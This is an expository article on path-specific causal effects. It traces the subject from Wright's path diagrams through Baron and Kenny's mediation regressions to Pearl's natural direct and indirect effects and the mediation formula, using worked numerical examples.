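# Path-specific causal effects and when they can be identified

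## Causal graphs, counterfactuals and identification

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that acts through chosen pathways. For example, a drug may lengthen life by shrinking a tumour but shorten it by straining the heart, and a doctor may want to know the size of one effect separately from the other. Path-specific effects are studied in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions rather than with association alone. The idea grew out of the path diagrams that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew in the 1920s, and epidemiologists, social scientists and computer scientists have worked on it since. Their work consists of defining these effects exactly and finding out whether any data could determine their size.

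In employment law, for example, an employer may not let an applicant's sex directly influence the hiring decision. Sex can also influence hiring through qualifications, for instance if schools steer fewer girls towards a technical degree, but a discrimination lawsuit is not about that influence. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, quotes a US appeals court's test from Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996), which is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age, sex, religion or national origin "and everything else had been the same".

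The total effect, meaning the difference that sex makes to the chance of being hired by any route, cannot show whether a firm breaks the rule. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants hold a certain qualification. Firm 1 ignores sex and hires 70% of qualified applicants and 20% of the others, so it hires 50% of the men and 40% of the women. Firm 2 ignores the qualification and hires 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The total effect is ten percentage points at both firms, but only Firm 2 breaks the rule. A firm can even break the rule when the total effect is zero. Suppose that in another trade 60% of the women and 40% of the men are qualified. A firm that hires 70% of qualified women and 20% of other women, but 80% of qualified men and 30% of other men, hires half of each sex.

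### Graphs, equations and interventions

Dividing an effect by route requires a notation that shows the routes. A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. An arrow from A to Y means that A, called a parent of Y, may influence Y by a route that does not pass through the other variables in the graph. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A by following arrows. In the hiring case, sex (A) has arrows to qualifications (M) and to the decision (Y), and qualifications also have an arrow to the decision. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow asserts that there is no direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be zero.

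A structural causal model adds one equation per variable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Let C be a person's prior education or motivation, A enrolment in the programme (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Y employment afterwards. The equations are

C = f_C(ε_C),  A = f_A(C, ε_A),  Y = f_Y(C, A, ε_Y).

The functions can have any form. The ε's are noise terms, which stand for every background factor the model leaves unexplained. Their values determine all the other variables, so the model represents each person as one setting of the noise, and the spread of the noise across the population produces the distribution of C, A and Y. Many authors also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which matters a good deal for path-specific effects. Wang and colleagues point out that the term "structural causal model"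 only sometimes includes this assumption, so it is best to state it separately.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the equation for A with A = a and leaving the other equations unchanged, which Pearl writes as do(A = a). The value that Y then takes for a given person is the potential outcome Y(a), which in the job-training model is f_Y(C, a, ε_Y). Each person has a Y(1) and a Y(0), but nobody can observe both. For someone who enrolled, Y(0) is unknown and the observed Y equals Y(1). Statisticians call this link between observed and potential outcomes consistency.

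Either step can fail. Giving a treatment may change how the outcome is reported, so that f_Y changes under the intervention. Consistency also requires a treatment with one clear meaning. A standard example of a poorly defined effect is "the effect of obesity on heart disease", which doesn't specify whether the weight would be lost through diet, surgery or illness. These would probably affect the heart differently. Sex in the hiring case is at least as problematic, because no single intervention counts as changing it.

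The total effect of moving A from a reference value a* to a is the average difference E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a*)]. If A also acts through a mediator M (a variable on a causal route from A to Y), setting A to a changes M too, and Y(a) is the outcome after M has responded. The total effect therefore includes the effects along every causal route from A to Y, which is why the results for Firm 1 and Firm 2 were alike.

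### Confounding and the g-formula

Random assignment makes a total effect easy to estimate. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the Job Search Intervention Study as its running example. Researchers invited 1,249 randomly chosen unemployed people to workshops on job-search skills and gave the remaining 552 a booklet of tips. Because the invitation, A, was randomized, no other variable has an arrow into it, and the difference in depressive symptoms between the groups estimates its total effect.

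People usually choose their own treatment. In the job-training example, educated and motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. A common cause of this kind confounds the comparison between those who enrolled and those who did not. The remedy is to compare people who have the same C. Suppose that the noise terms are independent. Among people with equal C, enrolment then depends only on ε_A and the potential outcome only on ε_Y, so A is independent of Y(a) given C. It follows that

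P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_c P(Y(a) = y | C = c) P(C = c)

= Σ_c P(Y(a) = y | A = a, C = c) P(C = c)

= Σ_c P(Y = y | A = a, C = c) P(C = c).

The first line splits the population by C, the second uses the independence, and the third uses consistency. The result contains only distributions of observed variables and is the g-formula for a three-variable graph. James Robins introduced the general version in 1986, though epidemiologists had known this special case as direct standardisation since the 1840s. For a larger graph with no hidden common causes, we write the joint distribution as a product of each variable's distribution given its parents, remove the factor for A, and set A to a in the remaining factors.

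Some invented figures for 1,000 people show the size of the correction. C is 1 for the motivated and 0 for the rest.

| Group | People | Employed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1, enrolled | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| C = 1, not enrolled | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| C = 0, enrolled | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| C = 0, not enrolled | 450 | 135 (30%) |

Of the 450 people who enrolled, 315 (70%) found work, compared with 205 (about 37%) of the 550 who did not enroll, a raw gap of 33 points. The g-formula weights each group's employment rate by the group's share of the whole population, which has 400 motivated and 600 less motivated people. With everyone enrolled, employment would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.62, and with nobody enrolled it would be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The total effect is 16 points, about half the raw gap.

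The calculation requires people in every row of the table. If all 400 motivated people had enrolled, there would be no 70% for motivated people who did not enroll, and any figure between 0% and 100% would fit the data. Positivity rules this out by requiring each treatment value to have a probability above zero at every value of C that occurs. Theorems about identification often assume a stronger condition, which Chen and Darwiche (2024) call strict positivity in *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*. It requires every combination of values of the observed variables to have positive probability.

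Which variables to adjust for depends on the graph. Pearl's back-door criterion requires a set of variables that contains no descendant of A and blocks every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that has an arrow on that path leaving it. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head also blocks the path, unless we condition on it or one of its descendants. Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. For example, two tosses of a fair coin are independent, but once we know that at least one came up tails, a head on the first toss implies a tail on the second. Similarly, comparing men and women with equal qualifications does not give the total effect of sex on hiring, because qualifications are on one of the causal paths from sex to hiring.

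### When the data fix an effect

The g-formula expresses a causal effect in terms of the distribution of the observed variables, but for some effects no such formula exists. Pearl gives the usual definition of identification. Under a set of assumptions, such as a graph, a target such as a total effect is identified if it has the same value in any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of the observed variables. To prove that a target is not identified, it is therefore enough to find two such models in which its value differs. Sample size doesn't matter, because the definition assumes that the analyst already knows the exact distribution.

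Suppose nobody had recorded C in the job-training data. We would know only that 45% of people enrolled, that 70% of those who enrolled found work, and that 37% of the others did. The model behind the table fits these figures, with a total effect of 16 points. So does a model in which C influences nothing, each person enrols with probability 0.45, and the programme raises employment from 37% to 70%, a total effect of 33 points. The graph permits this second model because its arrows allow for influence but don't require it. No amount of data on A and Y could distinguish the two models, but recording C would. *On Identifying Causal Effects* (Tian and Shpitser, 2009) gives a starker example, in which smoking and lung cancer may go together either because smoking causes cancer or because people with a genetic disposition to smoke also carry a gene that raises their cancer risk. In the second case,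 smoking has no effect on cancer.

Whether an effect is identified depends on the assumptions made. In the example, assuming that there are no hidden common causes would leave only the rival model, and the answer would be 33 points, whether or not that was correct. The definition also requires that, for every distribution the graph permits, all the models that fit agree on the effect. Chen and Darwiche give a graph whose target effect does not meet this requirement, although for certain distributions all the models that fit do agree on it.

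### What experiments add

The definition also applies to experimental data. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) assumes that the results of every possible experiment are available, along with observational data, and examines which quantities can be identified from them. Total effects can be identified this way. In the job-training example, randomising enrolment would give the 62% and the 46% directly, without measuring C.

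We can also calculate how many of the people who chose to enrol would have found work anyway, even though nobody observes Y(0) for them. The 46% from the trial is an average over those who would choose to enrol (45% of the population) and those who would not (55%). In the observational data, 37.3% of the second group find work without the programme. Solving 0.46 = 0.45x + 0.55 × 0.373 gives x = 0.57, so the programme raised employment among its participants from 57% to 70%. Shpitser and Pearl note that this algebra works for any binary treatment, whatever the graph.

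Even unlimited experiments can't determine how many people the programme helped, meaning people who would be in work with it and out of work without it. The trial gives the distribution of Y(1) from one group of people and the distribution of Y(0) from another, but not the joint distribution of the two within the same people. The net gain of 16 points could mean that the programme helped 16% and harmed nobody or, even when C is recorded, that it helped 42% and harmed 26%.

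Observational and experimental data cannot always determine counterfactuals, as an example with two coins shows. Let the treatment A and the noise term ε_Y be independent fair coins. In one model, Y equals ε_Y, so the treatment affects no one. In the other, Y equals ε_Y when A is 0 and its opposite when A is 1, so the treatment reverses everyone's outcome. Both models give the same distribution for every observation and every experiment.

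*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists six possible sources of information about an effect and classes five of them as trials that someone could run. The sixth is the joint probability of a person's outcomes under two different treatments, which no trial can measure. An analyst may still set it to zero on the subject-matter ground that the treatment harms nobody. In the job-training example, that assumption would fix the share of people helped at 16%.

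Such gaps are normal. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. They proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, data from one layer are not enough to settle questions at higher layers without further assumptions. The court's question about hiring belongs to the imagining layer. It changes the applicant's sex while keeping the qualifications that went with the original sex, so it involves two values of A for the same person at once.

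## Path coefficients in linear models, 1920s to 1980s

The first method for dividing an effect by path did not use counterfactuals. In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and these weights are enough to calculate the effect along any path. Sewall Wright worked out how to combine them while studying heredity in guinea pigs.

### Wright's diagrams

In 1920 Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity and how much from environment. He could not separate the two using only correlations between littermates, because littermates share both. As Dong (2024) describes in *Wright's path analysis*, he drew arrows to each animal's coat from its heredity, from the environment of its litter and from irregularities in its development. He gave each arrow a coefficient and solved for the unknown ones, using the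 observed correlations and Mendel's laws. Among animals that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and developmental irregularity for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the environment.

Wright described the general method in 1921. He wanted to measure "the direct influence along each separate path" (quoted in *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation*, 2016). A decade later, he stated the rule briefly in *Statistical Methods in Biology*. Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its mean, and each arrow has one coefficient. The correlation between two variables is then the sum of the contributions of all the paths that connect them, and each contribution is the product of the coefficients along its path. Some of these paths run through common causes, so to find a causal effect we add up only the contributions of paths on which every arrow points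 away from the cause and towards the outcome.

In another of Wright's examples, guinea pigs from large litters weigh less at birth, and the correlation between litter size and weight is −0.66. A large litter might shorten gestation or slow the animals' growth before birth. Geary (1975) reworks the figures in *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression*. The coefficient from litter size to gestation length is −0.48 and from gestation length to weight is 0.32, so this path contributes −0.15. The path through growth contributes −0.59 × 0.87 = −0.51, and the two contributions add up to −0.66. Wright concluded that litter size has more than three times as much linear effect through growth as through gestation.

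Nobody had measured growth, however, and Geary points out that "growth" in this calculation only means whatever determines weight apart from gestation length. Wright got the same −0.51 by regressing weight on litter size and gestation length together, which finds the weighted sum of the two that best predicts weight. He described the coefficient on litter size as its influence "in all other ways than through the gestation period". In modern terms, this is a direct effect with respect to one named mediator, gestation length.

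The product rule follows from substituting one equation into another. Leaving out constants, let

M = αA + ε_M,  Y = βA + γM + ε_Y.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (β + αγ)A + γε_M + ε_Y.

Raising A by one unit therefore raises Y by β directly and by αγ through M, whether or not the variables are standardized. The effect along a longer path is the product of all the coefficients on it. Each path has its own effect size even when several paths share a variable, which is not always true in nonlinear models.

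A regression coefficient is not always a path coefficient, as Wright showed with intelligence-test data collected by the psychologist Burks. He regressed children's scores on their parents' scores and a grade for the home environment. The coefficient on the home was +0.35 for adopted children but −0.13 for children who lived with their own parents, as if a better home lowered a child's score. Wright attributed the negative coefficient to the parents' score being a poor substitute for the child's heredity, which in the second group is correlated with both the parents' score and the home. His diagram for that group gave only four equations for five unknown coefficients, so the coefficients had no unique solution. He got a fifth equation by assuming that homes affect adopted and other children alike. A single positive effect of the home then fitted the correlations in both groups.

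### Baron and Kenny's regressions

Few statisticians took up path analysis at first. Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the time, regarded causation as a special case of correlation. Dong argues that the unfamiliar diagrams and the lack of model-based statistics also slowed the method's acceptance. Social scientists rediscovered it in the 1960s and developed it into structural equation models, which are systems of linear equations that can include variables nobody measures directly, such as self-esteem.

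In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a simple procedure for a single mediator, which became the standard one in their field. It uses three regressions:

1. Regress Y on A. The slope, τ, estimates the total effect.
2. Regress M on A. The slope estimates α.
3. Regress Y on A and M together. The slopes estimate β and γ.

Baron and Kenny took M to be a mediator if τ, α and γ all differed significantly from zero and β was smaller than τ. If β fell to zero, researchers called this full mediation. Pearl (2014) explains the reasoning in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*. Adjusting for M is supposed to block the path through M and leave only the direct effect β, so the indirect effect is the difference τ − β. The product αγ also estimates the indirect effect, and the two estimates are equal when the regressions use the same people.

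The sociologist Michael Sobel had published a significance test for the product in 1982. It divides the estimate of αγ by an approximate standard error,

√(α²s_γ² + γ²s_α²),

where s_α and s_γ are the standard errors of the two slopes. For example, if α is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.10 and γ is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.15, the product is 0.20 and its standard error is 0.085. The ratio is 2.35, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. The test assumes that the estimated product follows a normal distribution. Such products are usually skewed, so in small samples the test often misses real indirect effects, and many researchers now resample their data instead. Either way, the test deals only with sampling error. It can't show that αγ is the indirect effect in the first place.

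Requiring a significant total effect can also cause an analyst to miss effects along individual paths. The firm in the earlier example favoured men but hired half of each sex, so an analyst following the three steps would have stopped at the first regression. Kenny has since accepted that this step may be unnecessary.

### Interaction between treatment and mediator

The sum β + αγ depends on the effect of M being the same whatever the value of A. Suppose instead that a treatment A, which is 0 or 1, acts through

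M = 1 + 2A,  Y = A + 3M + 2AM.

The last term is an interaction, so each unit of M adds 3 to Y without treatment and 5 with it. An untreated person has M = 1 and Y = 3. A treated person has M = 3 and Y = 1 + 9 + 6 = 16, so the total effect is 13. If we treat someone but hold M at its untreated value of 1, Y is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, which makes the direct effect 3. The product of coefficients is 2 × 3 = 6. These add up to 9, and the remaining 4 belongs to neither because it arises only when A and M both change.

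We could add the 4 to either the direct or the indirect effect. If we hold M at its treated value of 3, the direct effect is 16 − 9 = 7, and 7 + 6 = 13. If we instead measure the indirect effect in treated people, raising M from 1 to 3 raises Y from 6 to 16, a gain of 10, and 3 + 10 = 13. The difference method and the product method, which agree in a linear model, now give 10 and 6. The direct effect at M = m is 1 + 2m, so the coefficient on A alone, which is 1, equals the direct effect only when M is 0, and M is never 0 in this example.

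An analyst who leaves out the interaction may not notice anything wrong. Suppose that M also varies for reasons unrelated to A or Y, equally in both groups. If half the people receive the treatment, the third regression gives a slope of 4 on M, halfway between 3 and 5. The indirect effect appears to be 8 and the direct effect 5, which add up to 13. If 90% receive the treatment, the same regressions give 9.6 and 3.4, even though the treatment works in the same way.

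Pearl illustrates a plausible interaction of this kind with invented figures for a training programme. More than three hours of homework a week raises the pass rate from 20% to 30% without the programme and from 40% to 80% with it, so no single γ describes the effect of the homework. According to Pearl, all attempts to extend the difference and product methods to nonlinear models have given distorted and conflicting results.

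A path coefficient can be misleading when the relationship is curved, even if there is no mediator. Freedman's critique of path analysis, *As Others See Us* (1987), gives the example of an outcome that equals the square of its cause, where the cause is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so the path coefficient is zero, although the cause completely determines the outcome.

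### A hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome

The regressions can also fail when every equation is linear. Suppose a school randomly assigns students to a programme. The programme adds an hour of daily homework and 10 points to a student's exam score. Motivation, which nobody records, also adds an hour and 10 points. Homework has no effect on the score. The data are as follows, with equal numbers of students in each row.

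| Programme | Motivated (unrecorded) | Hours of homework | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 70 |

The first regression correctly gives a total effect of 10 points, and the second correctly shows that the programme adds one hour of homework. The third wrongly gives a direct effect of zero, because students who did one hour of homework scored 60 whether or not they were in the programme. It also wrongly gives an effect of 10 points for each hour of homework. By Baron and Kenny's steps this is full mediation, although none of the effect passes through homework. A school that replaced the programme with an extra hour of required homework would lose the whole benefit.

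The error comes from comparing students who did the same amount of homework for different reasons. Among those who did one hour, the students without the programme were motivated and the students with it were not. In the graph, the programme and motivation both point to homework, so adjusting for homework makes them dependent, as with the two coin tosses. Pearl explains that adjusting for M only matches people with equal values of M and does not hold M fixed. Randomising A makes the first two regressions reliable but can't remove a common cause of M and Y.

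The difference method (10 − 0) and the product method (1 × 10) both give 10, but their agreement is no evidence that either is right. A second model, in which homework really does add 10 points an hour and neither the programme nor motivation affects scores in any other way, would produce the same three recorded columns, so the direct effect is not identified from them. The school could tell the two models apart by recording motivation or by randomising homework as well. Charles Judd and Kenny wrote in 1981 that researchers should control for common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Baron and Kenny's 1986 article did not mention this, and Pearl says that most researchers in the social and psychological sciences ignored it as a result.

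### The dispute over assumptions

Freedman thought this kind of neglect was typical of path analysis. "Nobody pays much attention to the assumptions," he wrote. For a coefficient to have a causal meaning, the data must have arisen as if nature had run an experiment, so that changing the cause would not change the noise term. In his example, a regression suggests that each extra year of education raises income by 5%. But family background affects both education and income, so the analyst adds it to the model, and then has to consider age, sex and ability as well. Freedman did not believe that social science theory could reliably specify which variables belong in such a model and how they are related.

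Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, reply that structural equation models were never meant to derive causes from correlations. Researchers supply causal assumptions, and the model gives the size of the effects if those assumptions are true. The strongest assumptions are those researchers make by leaving out arrows and treating noise terms as uncorrelated. Data could contradict some combinations of these assumptions. If four variables form a simple chain, for instance, the first and last should be uncorrelated among people with the same value of either variable between them. Bollen and Pearl add that passing such tests makes the assumptions more credible but does not prove them.

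This is a good answer to critics who think the method confuses correlation with causation. It is a weaker answer to Freedman, who acknowledged that Wright had stressed the assumptions but complained that later researchers rarely justified them. Researchers also can't test a model with one mediator against the correlations, because its three coefficients can fit any three correlations. Support for the assumption that M and Y have no hidden common cause must therefore come from knowledge of the subject or from further data.

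When their assumptions hold, linear models have an advantage in handling variables that confound the mediator and the outcome and are themselves affected by the treatment. Such variables cause serious difficulty for more general methods. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014) note in *Mediation analysis with intermediate confounding* that structural equation models deal with them naturally, though informally and with inflexible equations.

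Path coefficients give the correct direct and indirect effects if the equations are linear, contain no interactions and have the same coefficients for everyone. To see why the last condition matters, suppose that a treatment raises M by 2 in half the population, where M has no effect on Y. In the other half, the treatment doesn't change M, but each unit of M raises Y by 2. The average α and the average γ are both 1, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 1, even though the treatment doesn't affect anyone's Y through M.

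Estimating the coefficients by regression also requires uncorrelated noise terms. Pearl separates this requirement from the definitions, because in a linear model the direct effect is β and the indirect effect is αγ even when there are hidden common causes. In the homework example, the true values β = 10, α = 1 and γ = 0 correctly give a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of zero. The regressions give the wrong effects only because they estimate β as 0 and γ as 10.

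## Controlled and natural direct effects, 1992 to 2001

If a mediator affects treated and untreated people differently, no single coefficient measures the direct effect, so we define it with potential outcomes instead. Let Y(a, m) be the value Y would take for a given person if we set A to a and M to m. A direct effect is the change in Y when A changes and M stays the same. "Stays the same" can mean that we set M to one value for everybody, or that each person keeps the value M would have had without the treatment. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that researchers who used linear models never had to choose, because both meanings give the same number in those models.

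### What trials can and cannot separate

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined which trials could separate a direct effect from an indirect one. For example, a trial might assign some smokers to quit and record who develops high blood pressure and who later has a heart attack. How much of the effect of smoking on heart attacks does not go through blood pressure? For one person, Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" as

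Y(a, M(a*)) − Y(a*).

The first term is a nested counterfactual, the outcome if A were set to a and M took the value it would have had under a*.

Randomising the exposure does not reveal this term, and neither does a crossover trial, in which each person spends one period with the exposure and another without it. Suppose that someone has high blood pressure and chest pain while smoking and has neither while not smoking. Even if the first period has no lasting influence on the second, four explanations fit this record:

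- Smoking causes the pain at any blood pressure, and blood pressure has no effect.
- High blood pressure causes the pain, whether or not the person smokes.
- The pain requires both.
- Either one is enough.

The direct effect equals the total effect under the first and last explanations and is zero under the other two. To decide between them, we would have to see the person smoke with normal blood pressure, which never happens in this trial.

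If a drug kept blood pressure normal, researchers could run a trial that randomises both smoking and the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that researchers can use this trial to separate the two effects if smoking and blood pressure never interact to cause disease, although they must use the g-formula because ordinary adjustment remains biased. If smoking and blood pressure do interact, researchers cannot separate the effects with this trial, but they can still estimate the fraction of smoking-caused disease that doctors could prevent by controlling blood pressure. With data on additional confounders, they can estimate that fraction without the drug.

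In principle, a researcher could observe Y(a, M(a*)) directly by setting A to a*, noting M, returning each person to their original state, and then setting A to a and M to the noted value. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) restates this procedure from the 1992 article. Returning people to their original state is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death.

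In 2013, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed a design for reversible outcomes that comes close to this procedure. The experimenter observes a person's mediator under one treatment, then switches the treatment while holding the mediator at the observed value (Imai 2022, *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*). The design requires that the first period not affect the second, and that setting the mediator have the same effect as letting it arise naturally. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests adapting the design to surveys in which people repeatedly choose between invented profiles, such as political candidates. Interviewing people again weeks later would make it more plausible that their earlier answers did not influence their later ones, but would often cost more.

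### Three definitions

According to Pearl, researchers took the 1992 result to mean that effects defined by nested counterfactuals had no empirical content, and neglected them for nine years. In 2001 he revived Robins and Greenland's direct effect under the name "natural", gave a matching definition of the indirect effect, and stated conditions under which data identify both. With averages over the population, Pearl defined

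controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(a*, m)]

natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*)]

natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a*)].

There is one controlled direct effect for each value m, but only one natural direct effect. Both natural effects are comparisons with Y(a*), which equals Y(a*, M(a*)) because M takes its reference value when we set A to a* and do not intervene on M.

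Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches, which patients relieve with aspirin. One patient takes aspirin if and only if he takes the drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, his outcomes are as follows.

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | Ill | Ill |
| Drug | Ill | Recovers |

If we don't control aspirin, the patient is in the top left cell without the drug and in the bottom right cell with it, so the total effect is a recovery. The controlled direct effect is also a recovery if we give aspirin in both cases, but it is zero if we withhold aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps aspirin at the untreated level, which is none. The natural indirect effect is also zero, because aspirin doesn't help without the drug. Neither natural effect includes a benefit that requires both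 the drug and aspirin.

The example also shows why there is no controlled indirect effect. Fixing the patient's aspirin intake blocks the path through aspirin and leaves the direct path open. An indirect effect would require blocking only the direct path, but that path has no intermediate variable to fix. Fixing the drug itself would block both paths. Pearl's definition avoids the problem by withholding the drug and giving the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if given the drug. That amount is a potential outcome and can differ from patient to patient.

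Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't solve the problem. For this patient, the remainder is a whole recovery if we withhold aspirin and nothing if we give it. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, tried the subtraction on an invented population without confounding, in which the treatment and the mediator could each cause the outcome but never prevent it. The total effect was 0.47, and the controlled direct effects were 0.10 and 0.57. Subtraction gave an "indirect effect" of either 0.37 or −0.10, and the negative value makes no sense when neither variable can prevent the outcome. Subtraction worked in a second population, where the treatment and the mediator did not interact in any individual. In a real population, finding the same controlled direct effect at every value of M does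 not prove that such interactions are absent, because opposite interactions in different people can cancel out.

In 1986, Robins had also considered another kind of direct effect, which compares outcomes only among people whose M would be the same with or without the treatment. It does not require intervening on M, but it leaves out everyone whose M responds to the treatment, including the aspirin patient. If the treatment changes M in everyone, the effect is undefined.

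### The mediation formula

To calculate either natural effect from data, we have to express a nested counterfactual in terms of observed variables. Assume for now that A, M and Y have no common causes apart from A's own effects on M and Y. Then

E[Y(a, M(a*))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a*) = m] P(M(a*) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a*) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m] P(M = m | A = a*).

The first line groups people by the value M would have under a*. In the group where that value is m, Y(a, M(a*)) equals Y(a, m). The third line uses consistency and the absence of confounding to replace potential outcomes with observed ones, as in the g-formula.

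The second line drops the condition M(a*) = m, and this is where cross-world independence enters. The step requires Y(a, m) to be independent of M(a*), although one describes a world in which A is a and the other a world in which A is a*. Putting the result into Pearl's definitions gives the mediation formulas:

NDE = Σ_m {E[Y | A = a, M = m] − E[Y | A = a*, M = m]} P(M = m | A = a*)

NIE = Σ_m E[Y | A = a*, M = m] {P(M = m | A = a) − P(M = m | A = a*)}.

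The natural direct effect is thus an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value of M is under a*. The second formula replaces the old product of coefficients and combines the response of Y to M with the response of M to A, without assuming that either is linear.

A structural causal model with independent noise terms (NPSEM-IE) implies cross-world independence, because M(a*) varies between people only through ε_M, and Y(a, m) only through ε_Y. The weaker single-world model (FFRCISTG) implies only that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a), with the same a in both. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes that no randomised experiment could show both Y(a, m) and M(a*) for the same person. Pearl agrees that no experimental design can guarantee cross-world independence, but considers assuming it much like the usual assumption of no common causes, a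 view others dispute.

Separate experiments on the two links of the indirect route do not remove the need for such an assumption. Multiplying the two average effects gave the wrong answer in an earlier example, and it can also give the wrong sign. In a case from Imai, each link has an average effect of 0.2, but the average indirect effect is −0.2. This could happen if the treatment raises M by 1 in a fifth of people, and M lowers Y by 1 in those same people. In another two fifths, M would raise Y by 1 but not respond to the treatment, and in the rest neither link would exist.

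### The no-confounding conditions

Most studies also have to deal with common causes of the three variables. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, list the usual conditions. Given a set of recorded covariates C, there must be

1. no remaining confounding of A and Y;
2. no remaining confounding of M and Y;
3. no remaining confounding of A and M;
4. no variable that A affects and that confounds M and Y.

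The controlled direct effect requires only the first two conditions, while the natural effects require all four. When they hold and the noise terms are independent, we apply the mediation formulas within each group of people with the same C and average the results over the distribution of C. For example,

NDE = Σ_c Σ_m {E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a*, m, c]} P(m | a*, c) P(c).

Randomising A satisfies the first and third conditions but not the second, which failed in the homework example because motivation was not recorded. Randomising M as well, in a separate trial, makes the controlled direct effects easy to estimate. The fourth condition concerns the graph, and no trial can make it true. If A affects a confounder L of M and Y, then Y(a, M(a*)) depends both on L's value under a and, through M, on its value under a*.

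Pearl showed in 2014 that analysts can use different covariates to adjust for different kinds of confounding. In his example, socioeconomic background affects both enrolment in a school programme and homework, intelligence affects enrolment and exam scores, and reading skill affects homework and scores. An analyst can adjust for reading skill throughout and add each of the other two only where it is needed. In some graphs, separate adjustments are essential because adjusting for every recorded variable at once creates bias.

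### A worked example

Pearl's example of a training programme, mentioned earlier for its interaction, shows how much these effects can differ. A is 1 for students in the programme, M is 1 for those who do more than three hours of homework a week, and Y is 1 for those who pass the exam. The data are invented and represent a randomised trial in which nothing confounds homework and passing.

| | Little homework (M = 0) | Much homework (M = 1) | Share doing much homework |
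|---|---|---|---|
| No programme (A = 0) | 20% pass | 30% pass | 40% |
| Programme (A = 1) | 40% pass | 80% pass | 75% |

The controlled direct effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 if everyone does much homework and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 if everyone does little. The natural direct effect weights these by the amount of homework students do without the programme:

NDE = 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.32.

For the natural indirect effect, students stay out of the programme but do as much homework as it would have led them to do. Much homework adds 10 points to the pass rate outside the programme, and the share of students doing it rises by 35 points:

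NIE = (0.30 − 0.20) × (0.75 − 0.40) = 0.035.

The total effect is larger than the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. With the programme, 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 of students pass. Without it, 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.24 pass. The total effect is therefore 0.46, but the natural effects add up to only 0.355. The pass rates for the four combinations of programme and homework explain the remaining 0.105.

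| | Homework as without the programme | Homework as with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 24% | 27.5% |
| Programme | 56% | 70% |

The natural direct effect is the step from 24% to 56%, and the natural indirect effect is the step from 24% to 27.5%. To get from 24% to 70% by way of 56%, we need the step along the bottom row, which is 14 points. Pearl expresses this step as an effect of the reverse transition, from a back to a*. Taking students who are in the programme and cutting their homework to what it would have been without it changes the pass rate by −0.14. This is the natural indirect effect of the reverse transition, and the identity is

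TE(a* → a) = NDE(a* → a) − NIE(a → a*),

or 0.46 = 0.32 − (−0.14). Going by way of 27.5% instead gives TE(a* → a) = NIE(a* → a) − NDE(a → a*), or 0.46 = 0.035 − (−0.425). In a linear model without interaction, reversing the transition only changes an effect's sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up in the familiar way. Here more homework raises the pass rate by 40 points in the programme and by 10 points outside it. The difference of 30 points, times the 35-point rise in the share doing much homework, is the missing 0.105.

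Robins and Greenland had called the bottom step the total indirect effect, so their two effects always add up to the total. Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect. In his view, this remainder does not describe the change from a* to a, as the total and direct effects do, which makes the two routes hard to compare. He uses both numbers but describes them differently. About 30% of the programme's effect (0.14 of 0.46) would disappear without its influence on homework, and that influence alone could achieve under 8% (0.035 of 0.46).

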